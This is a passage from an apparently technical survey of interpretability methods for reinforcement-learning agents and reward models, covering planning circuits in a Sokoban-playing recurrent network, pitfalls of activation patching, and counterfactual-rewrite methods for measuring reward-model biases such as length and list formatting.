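Researchers can forecast the consequences of a finished agent's actions. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) takes a fixed policy and trains two new critics on its behaviour, one to predict the reward it will earn and one to predict the risk that it will break a safety rule. The risk estimates were off by less than 33.5%, which leaves room for sizeable errors. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the new critics learn from fresh episodes what the policy's actions lead to and can't show what the original training led the agent to expect.

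### Extra predictors as an explanation

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also record more during training, but they divide it by source of reward. One predictor might track the goal and another the stairs. Each learns from the agent's own experience and receives only the rewards from its source, with any minus sign removed:

U(s, a) = |reward from this source| + γ × highest U in the next state

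When a user asks why a robot went down instead of up, a simulator runs both routes and the program compares the predictors along them. The answer might be that the route up passes close to the stairs, so going down is safer.

In a study with 81 people, 86% of those who saw such explanations correctly predicted the agent's route in both later episodes, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation. The figures for the other two kinds of explanation tested were 63% and 67%, and the differences between these and the 86% were not statistically significant.

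Alabdulkarim and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely the predictors agree with the agent. In a small grid world, they subtracted the danger predictor's output from the goal predictor's output for each action. The action with the highest result matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one predictor was strong.

The formula may explain some of the mismatch. It assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest U, which for the stairs predictor is the action leading most directly to the stairs. The predictor therefore measures how near the stairs are, even if the agent would walk safely past them. Yau and colleagues' map instead follows the agent's preferred action.

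The agreement was much closer in Crafter, where 15 predictors tracked achievements such as collecting wood, making a sword or staying healthy. In this version, the predictors learned by the same algorithm as the agent. The sum of the positive predictions minus the sum of the negative ones was within 3.13% of the agent's value estimate on average, over nine runs on one map.

This shows that the predictors jointly learned to forecast the agent's reward. But we should expect a close match however the policy works, because accurate estimates of any agent's expected separate rewards add up to its expected total reward.

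Matching the agent's value doesn't show that each predictor is right, either. If the agent's value is 8, the goal and danger predictors could give 10 − 2 or 9 − 1. In Crafter, the diamond was worth 50 points and every other achievement between −1 and 1. When the agent's value is near 50, an error of 3.13% is about 1.6 points, which is more than any other achievement is worth, so the predictor for fighting zombies could be badly wrong without changing the total much.

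The predictors are separate networks that the agent doesn't use when it acts, so the explanation can be wrong even if every predictor is accurate. For example, the robot might take the lower route because it follows a strip of carpet that happens to lead away from the stairs. The stairs predictor would be correct about the danger, but the danger wouldn't be the reason the robot took that route. To test the explanation, researchers could block off the stairs or move the carpet and watch which way the robot goes.

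## Sokoban: testing whether an agent plans by changing its internal state

Yau and colleagues' belief map recorded where an agent expected to go, but the agent never used the map to choose an action. A different agent might work out a route inside its own network and then follow it. The best-studied agent that may do this plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner with no target is stuck there and the level becomes unsolvable. The levels in the studies below usually have four boxes in an 8 × 8 area.

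### An agent that does better when it waits

Some game-playing programs plan explicitly, by trying out moves in a model of the game and comparing the results before they act. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent with no such model or planning procedure, which learned Sokoban from reward alone. Its usual version has three layers, each with 32 channels laid out like the board, so every square has 32 activations in each layer. The network runs through its layers three times before each move (each pass is a "tick") and carries its activations over to the next move.

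The DRC behaves as if it plans, because it solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found that six such "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without the extra steps, the agent failed some levels that it solved with them. In those failed attempts, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early, which can block the other boxes.

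The agent also gets extra thinking time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every move lowers its score by 0.1 points. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original route for at least the next 30 moves in 60% or more of the levels.

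This is good evidence that the agent uses the time for computation, but that computation may not be planning. Each convolution in the network carries information only one square across the board, so an agent that followed learned rules of thumb might also need several passes to process the whole level.

### Reading a plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They looked for two concepts that might make up such plans. For each square of the board, these are the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers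 could label the squares only after the episode had ended.

The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes. A probe takes the 32 activations at one square, computes a weighted sum for each of the five answers, and picks the answer with the highest sum. The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. They therefore used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections, and averaged it over the five answers.

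A probe might also compute the answer itself from the positions of the boxes and walls. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. Giving the probes the neighbouring squares' activations as well barely helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that worked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the probes' F1 scores rose over the 15 extra ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent later did, though the plan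 itself did not necessarily get better.

None of this shows that the agent acts on the plan, because a network can contain information that its policy ignores. In the room with two doors, for example, a probe might decode the lamp's position perfectly from an agent that follows the mat. The DRC's critic has to estimate future reward, which depends partly on how far the boxes have to travel. The network could therefore compute the routes for the critic while the policy chose its moves in some other way.

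### Writing in a different plan

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed it. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding that list to the activations at a square makes the probe more likely to give that answer there:

new activations = old activations + the probe's weights for the desired answer

They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. (Each set consisted of 25 designs, rotated and reflected.) Normally the agent takes the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route at every step, and added the direction of the long route at its first square until the agent or box had passed it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size:

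| Layer edited | Agent takes long way, probe weights | Agent takes long way, random vectors | Box takes long route, probe weights | Box takes long route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights clearly did better than the random vectors, and in the published examples the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. But the random vectors' results varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation across the five vectors was 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have worked in over 40% of the levels. With only two sensible routes, almost any change that stops the agent from taking the short one may send it down the long one.

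Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, using about 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change to the activations that would raise a probe's score to a chosen value. Suppose a probe's weights are (1, 1) and the activations are (1, 3), so the score is 4. To raise it to 10, they would add 3 to each activation. They report that they needed this more precise method to see any effect in the difficult levels.

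They also tried probes for other things, such as which box the agent would push next. "Best case" in this table means that the edit worked for at least one of the alternatives they tried:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edit changes the action as intended, average | Edit changes the action as intended, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
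| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing the agent's internal state along either one usually had no effect. From the F1 scores alone, one would have concluded that the agent uses all of this information. But the failed edits don't prove that the agent ignores it, because a probe can find a direction that correlates with the information the agent uses but isn't the direction the agent reads it from.

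Counting the best case makes the 82.5% figure generous, but there is a reason for doing so: the agent often resisted edits that would have got a box stuck. If the researchers stopped editing after steering it towards a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. They suspect this happens because they edited the activations at only one square, while those at other squares still held the original plan.

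### From probes to circuits

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found they could read the agent's plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 of them "path channels". Most of these correspond to one direction each. For example, a "box right" channel is active at the squares from which the agent will later push a box right.

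They then erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute short-term information. This lowered the success rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. For a random 37 of the path channels, the drop was 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

Editing the box channels changed the agent's action 86.3% of the time, only slightly above the earlier probe's 82.5%. For the agent's own direction, the rate rose much more, from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

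Because single channels hold the directions, the researchers could also examine the weights between them to see how the network builds a route:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate the path channels at nearby squares.
2. Other weights extend each route a square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. A wall produces negative activations. The same weights pass these back along the route and erase its last few squares, which lets another branch grow.
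4. If two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

They tested several of these steps by intervention. When they made the negative activations at a wall positive, the planned route went straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, this change stopped the network from erasing a route in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for imminent moves, where negative activations also have other uses. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

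Another experiment tested the agent's apparent preference for short routes. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and one 7, with two squares missing from each. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. Normally the agent takes a short route because the network finishes it first. Saying that the agent prefers shorter routes would therefore predict its ordinary play well but misdescribe the mechanism, which has no separate measure of length. The evidence comes from a single level with an artificial starting state, but it is consistent with how the network's weights work.

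Whether this counts as planning depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later account does include competing routes and a way of discarding bad ones, which seems enough to meet Bush and colleagues' definition. But the network discards routes because they hit walls or have weaker activations, and the activations don't appear to track the reward, since they leave out the penalty for each step.

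### When an edit works through an idle pathway

An edit can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for activation patching, the method Mini and colleagues used when they swapped activations between mazes. Patching can also change only one direction, a particular combination of activations, and leave everything else the same.

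Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It has three hidden units, and its output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. Units 1 and 3 copy the input and unit 2 is always 0. The output ignores unit 1. Suppose the input is 1 and someone patches in activations from an input of 5:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, patched along unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
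| 1, patched along units 1 and 2 together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches produce exactly the output for an input of 5. But normally unit 2 is always 0 and unit 1 has no effect, so the second patch works through a pathway the network never uses. It works because unit 1 differs between the two inputs, and patching the two units together turns that difference into a change in unit 2.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just before naming the person John gives milk to, so the right next word is "Mary". The researchers searched for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. In a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, patching the best direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%.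 After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the lead. A direction in the model's main channel of communication between layers reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After a similar removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this removal test can reject correct explanations. They apply it to unit 3 in the copying network, which does carry the input. After the removal, the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 would count as an illusion under the test.

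That result depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, but note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. In this example, rescaling removes the problem because the patch then gives 5, although Wu and colleagues claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. However, the patch for the idle pathway then also gives 5. The network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden units can affect that output, and the removal turns both patches into the same patch. The test therefore can't distinguish them here, with or without rescaling.

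Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the suspect direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that halving the lead is a large effect for one component when several contribute to the answer. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how the network represents things. An idle pathway may be as good as any other for steering a model, but it doesn't explain what the model does on ordinary inputs. For that purpose, the comparison with the whole-layer patch is a good reason to doubt the suspect direction.

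*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of interventions, not just this kind of patch, push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, or "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers still lack a principled way to tell harmless cases from pernicious ones, partly because nobody knows the true mechanism of a real network.

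This doubt applies to the early Sokoban edits. Bush and colleagues' random vectors sometimes worked, and Taufeeque and colleagues chose the strength of their edits by searching for the largest effect. They warn that overly strong edits make the agent act at random.

The path channels are much harder to dismiss. They are active in ordinary play, at the squares and in the directions the boxes will later take. The erasure experiment is especially useful because it removes information instead of adding any. Erasing a pathway the agent never uses shouldn't hurt its performance, yet the agent solved far fewer levels. Erasure can also create unusual states, but the same procedure did much less harm when applied to the other channels. Measuring how far the edited activations lie from those in ordinary play would still help.

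### More than one circuit can pass

Even if every intervention stays within the natural range, different explanations may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either.

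The researchers looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. They also looked for places in the network where each of two candidate algorithms might be running. They counted a match as perfect only if changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

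Tiny networks trained on a single trivial task may be a special case. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once, but it rose steeply with the network's size. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and argues that this follows from how large networks pack information together. In tests on real language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

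Which components an experiment identifies also depends on the type of intervention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how corrupting one component at a time reveals every link in a chain, but misses parallel pathways when either is sufficient. Restoring components in a corrupted run reveals those parallel pathways, but does not reveal every link in a chain.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for many purposes, but two incompatible accounts of the same computation can't both be faithful to it, even if both are useful.

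The Sokoban evidence reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Many different circuits could reproduce the agent's moves, but Taufeeque and colleagues' account also has to fit the weights, which are the same for every level, and it led to successful predictions about new situations. For instance, the agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because its planned routes faded before they were complete. A 20% increase in the weights that maintain and extend the routes let it solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. An account that only fitted past games would probably not have suggested that change.

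Four more copies of the agent, trained from different random starts, had similar path channels and similar weights connecting those channels. This makes the findings less likely to be specific to one network. However, the automatic search looked for the kinds of channel the researchers had already described, so it couldn't have found a competing explanation. The three main Sokoban papers also aren't fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three.

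Other agents may divide up the work of planning differently. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied similar probes to other recurrent Sokoban agents. A four-layer agent began with a more complete plan than a two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over its first few moves and solved nearly as many levels.

The account of the original agent is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of its channels. They can't explain how it decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses.

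## Reward models: finding out which features of an answer raise the score

The agents in CoinRun and Sokoban earned rewards according to rules written by people. A language model trained on human preferences learns instead from the scores of a reward model, which is a second network to explain. Developers want to know whether an answer's length, tone or correctness affected its score, because training will push the language model towards whatever raises the score.

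*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. One answer works through the algebra in steps and arrives at v = 24. Another gives only v = 4 and a confidence of 95%. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored the first answer 4.8 and the second 2.4. Both are wrong, since v = −1, so a correct result can't explain the gap. The steps, the length and the lack of a confidence figure could all have contributed.

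The way reward models learn makes this hard to untangle. For each pair of answers that people compared, training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a lead into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points, 0.69 if the answers tie, and 2.13 if the preferred answer trails by 2. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for preferring an answer, so the model can use any feature that tends to accompany preferred answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of two answers had a structured format, such as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A model that could use only this feature would minimize its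 loss by giving structured answers a lead of 0.64, because σ(0.64) is 65.5%.

### Saliency maps of a learned reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made saliency maps of networks that predict reward from game screens. In one grid world, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The true reward depends on where the goal was before the move, because the agent covers the block when it arrives. The map suggested that the network relied almost entirely on the screen after the move. The researchers guessed that it had learned a different rule, "0 if a goal block is visible, 1 if not", and confirmed this with handmade screens. Deleting the goal raised the output to nearly 1, and adding a second goal lowered it to nearly 0 even when the agent had just reached the first.

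In a world with two goals, this network therefore gave the wrong rewards, about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. But agents trained on these rewards did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still got a higher reward than anything else.

Something similar happened in Seaquest, where the most salient region was the on-screen score. Removing the score made the predicted rewards much noisier, but agents could still learn from them, reaching a return of 540 compared with 712 when the score was visible. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency methods flag many changes that are irrelevant to behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the outputs greatly but leaves the best policy the same. A slight change in the outputs can also change the policy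 completely, as when the rewards of the two best states are swapped.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose removing irrelevant differences before looking at a reward. They use the fact that the following change never affects which policy is best, whatever function Φ one chooses:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Their program searches for the Φ that makes the reward simplest. It recovered simple rewards that the researchers had deliberately obscured in this way, but grid-world rewards learned from preferences stayed noisy. For a language model whose episode ends after one answer, the formula just subtracts an amount that depends on the prompt. The difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is therefore what matters, and methods based on rewriting measure that difference.

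### Why one rewrite isn't enough

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) explains why comparing the average scores of answers labelled positive and negative can fail to show whether a reward model favours positive sentiment. If the negative answers happen to contain more typos, they may score lower even if sentiment has no effect on the score.

A counterfactual rewrite is meant to avoid this problem. A language model is instructed to change only one attribute of the answer, and the reward model scores both versions. But language models rarely make only the requested change. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Reber and colleagues used, also fixed typos. If the requested change was to sentiment, the original and the rewrite then differ in spelling too, and the change in score reflects both.

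Their solution is to rewrite twice and ignore the original's score:

1. Take an answer that has the attribute and ask the language model to remove it.
2. Ask the language model to put the attribute back into the rewritten answer.
3. Subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second.
4. For an answer that lacks the attribute, add it first and then remove it, and subtract the second score from the first.
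5. Average the differences over all the answers.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should make no difference, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that did start with one. These are the scores of two reviews:

| Original review | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of a vowel, one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, two rewrites |
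|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Comparing the two originals would suggest that a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Using one rewrite gives an average effect of −1.0, and using two gives −0.05. Across the full data set, the first two estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

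The method relies on two assumptions. One is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when making a review negative as when making it positive. The other is that the score is a sum, A + E. A depends on the attribute and on everything that rewriting leaves alone, and E depends on whatever rewriting changes by accident. The difference between the two rewrites is then

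(A with the attribute + E₂) − (A without it + E₁)

E₁ and E₂ have the same average, so they cancel over many answers and leave the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove this, but they say the proof shows only that the method can work under some conditions.

One of their published samples shows how the first assumption can fail. When GPT-4o rewrote an answer to make its sentiment negative, a list of what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do became a list of what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when a second rewrite made the sentiment positive again. The method treats the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as the effect of sentiment, although the negative version is probably false as well as negative. Rewriting twice can't separate sentiment from truth if the two always change together.

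### Length, lists and jargon

The correction greatly reduces the measured effect of length. Reber and colleagues publish eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter, with their scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher with one rewrite and 0.002 higher with two. Eight answers are too few to rely on, but in the full results, too, simple comparisons gave much larger effects of length than double rewrites did. The researchers suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artifact of how people measured it. Another reward model, whose developers had tried to remove its length bias, had improved less than simple comparisons suggested and may have begun to penalize complexity.

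Length still affects the scores some reward models give, but not always in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded versions 477. An older reward model ranked correct answers above wrong ones far more often when the correct answers were padded. Several newer models did the reverse, and could score a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the bias toward long answers from the training data had created the opposite bias.

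They made the padded answers with a single rewrite, so other changes may account for part of the gap. They also intervened inside the reward models. They subtracted the average activations for concise answers from those for padded ones to get a direction p of length 1, then removed that direction from each answer's activations h:

new h = h − (p·h)p

This narrowed the gap between padded and unpadded answers without making the models less accurate. So the direction affects the score, but it may represent more than length, because it would also include anything else the rewriting changed. The same technique worked less well for sycophancy, excessive agreement with the user.

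A well-measured effect isn't necessarily a fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to study five features, and had people compare 100 pairs of answers for each. They report that reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Yet the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs testing structure, compared with more than half of those testing jargon and vagueness. "This model rewards lists" can therefore be a faithful explanation of a model that does what its developers wanted.

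### Reasons that nobody listed in advance

For each of these tests, someone has to choose the attribute first. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) start with a pair of answers and a list of 15 attributes, rewrite the answers along each attribute, and check which rewrites reverse the reward model's preference. Whether a preference reverses depends partly on how close the two original scores were. If making the preferred answer less clear lowers its score by 1.5 points, the preference reverses if that answer led by 1 point but not if it led by 4, even though clarity had the same effect in both cases.

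A preset list also can't reveal a quirk that nobody thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that a leading reward model often favours redundant spacing and made-up content, which a preset list would be unlikely to include. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to distil a reward model into a readable scoring guide. Like a decision tree that matches an agent's actions, the guide is a stand-in, so it could match the reward model's scores while relying on different features.

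He and colleagues train a language model to explain a reward model's preferences and test each reason it gives:

1. The explainer receives a prompt and two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher. It writes short reasons for the difference, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".
2. A second language model checks that the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored answer and absent or much weaker in the other. It also picks out the phrases that show this.
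3. That model adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both rewrites. The reason passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.

The explainer first learns from reasons written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and further training raises the probability of reasons that passed and lowers that of reasons that failed. He and colleagues tested it on 300 new pairs, with three reasons for each. The table gives the share of reasons that passed for each of three reward models. The ranges cover explainers built on three different language models.

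| Source of the reasons | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from the contrastive method | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainer, before training on test results | 32–33% | 25–28% | 36–40% |
| Explainer, after training on test results | 44–48% | 38–41% | 43–45% |

Training on the test results helped. But even the best explainer's reasons failed 52% of the time, so a reader shouldn't assume that a reason is true without seeing its test result.

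### What a passed test is worth

If edits moved scores up or down at random, half of all additions and half of all removals would succeed, and a quarter of reasons would pass. The contrastive method's attributes did worse on FsfairX, where 27% of additions and 28% of removals succeeded. A rewriter that tended to lower scores would have hurt the additions but helped the removals, so it can't explain both figures. The most likely explanation is that reasons rejected in step 2 count as failures. The percentages support this, since the best result, 48.44%, matches 436 out of the total of 900 reasons.

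If so, the explainer's lead may come partly from describing real differences between the two answers more often, not only from identifying what the reward model responds to. In a separate test, a language model was given only a reason and the two answers, and picked the answer that fitted the reason better. It picked the answer FsfairX had scored higher about 89–92% of the time with the trained explainer's reasons, and 74–75% with reasons from GPT-4o or the contrastive method. The contrastive method was also at a disadvantage because GPT-4o had to choose three of the method's broad attributes for every pair, whether or not they suited the pair.

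The test is also biased towards passing, because it always adds to the lower-scored answer and removes from the higher-scored one. Almost any edit might improve a poor answer or spoil a good one, so a reason could pass without being relevant. He and colleagues made random edits for comparison, but only had language models grade their quality. Scoring those edits with the reward model would have shown how often a meaningless reason passes.

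The paper mentions RATE's double rewrite but doesn't use it. It compares each rewrite's score directly with the original's, so accidental improvements count in favour of the reason. To check the rewrites, He and colleagues had those for 50 pairs graded by two language models, one of which had written them. The average grades were between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10.

An edit can get a high grade for carefulness and still change more than the intended feature. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the reason being tested was that the better answer responds directly before giving context. The lower-scored answer was muddled and at one point implied that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front raised its score by 2.7 points, but made it more clearly correct as well as more direct. The edit that removed directness was cleaner, because it kept the same fact and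 moved it to the end of the answer, and it lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how synonyms and other rewording that preserves an answer's meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. The researchers searched for edits that cause these reversals, so ordinary rewording probably causes fewer.

Only the direction of each change counts, so a reason can pass with a tiny effect. The sizes of the effects can also be hard to interpret together. Another prompt asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. The better answer explains that it has none, and scores 6.7 points higher than the worse one. Three reasons passed, and adding each of them separately to the worse answer raised its score by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points. These increases add up to nearly twice the gap, so they can't be separate shares of it. Perhaps more than one of the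 rewrites corrected the claim that a MacBook has four legs.

Training the explainer on this test makes these flaws more serious, because it rewards any reason that passes, regardless of why it passes. If adding "supporting detail" usually lets the rewriter improve a weak answer, the explainer will learn to cite supporting detail. He and colleagues used different language models to rewrite answers in training and in the final evaluation, which guards against an explainer that exploits one rewriter's quirks but not against flaws in the test itself. An evaluation with double rewrites would be more convincing.

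The explanations were somewhat useful for repairing reward models. He and colleagues looked at cases where the reward model disagreed with people, collected reasons that had passed the test, and grouped them into likely biases such as padding. They then added these features to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward models to keep scoring those answers lower. On a benchmark of misleading answers, RM-Mistral's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations. For Skywork, the advantage over ordinary data was only 0.4 points.

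### From the score to the policy

Even a perfect explanation of a reward model would not explain the language model trained on it. CoinRun rewarded the agent only for collecting the coin, yet the agent learned to run to the right.

Flaws in the reward don't always show up in the agent's behaviour either. Michaud and colleagues' network rewarded the absence of goal blocks, yet agents trained on it still went to the goals. They point out that if the world also contained an object that destroys goal blocks, the agent would have an incentive to go to that object instead. The same explanation of the reward therefore implies different behaviour depending on what the agent can do.

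For language models, the effect also depends on how training uses the score. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the policy that strikes the best balance between the two. For any two answers to a prompt, it satisfies

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((score of A − score of B) / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a reward model gives lists half a point more than the same content in prose, and the language model initially writes lists 1% of the time. With λ = 1, the ideal policy writes them 1.6% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it writes them 60% of the time. The reward model is identical in both cases, so studying it alone wouldn't reveal which of these would happen.

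Training may not reach the best policy, and two rewards with the same best policy can still produce different agents, because one may be easier to learn from. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how strongly the bias it studies affects real systems. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) measured the effect of a planted bias by training a reward model to favour a certain kind of answer when the prompt contained a marked document. The bias in the reward model was 0.48 on one data set and 0.53 on another, but only about 0.08 and 0.12 in the language models trained on its scores. By this measure, 17% to 23% of the bias carried over. Other biases may carry over more strongly, particularly with a weaker penalty.

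A direct test would edit the reward model and then train policies on the original and edited versions. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a way to reduce a reward model's biases involving attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy by editing only the weights of its final layer. Researchers could then check whether the resulting policies differ in these attributes. As with retraining on altered data, they would need several runs per version to rule out chance.

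## Crafter: language models that explain another agent

He and colleagues trained a language model to explain a reward model's scores. Language models can also explain agents that play games or control other systems. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five language-model programs that picks an explanation tool to suit a user's question, runs it and puts the result into words, so the user doesn't have to know which tool to use or how to read its output. But a language model can write a fluent answer from general knowledge even when the tool's output is wrong, and people tend to trust fluent answers. He and Aishwarya (2025, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*) found that people who could ask about an AI system in conversation understood it better and trusted it more than people with a dashboard of explanations. Both groups relied on the system too much, and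 conversations run by language-model agents increased this overreliance.

### Explaining the agent one would expect

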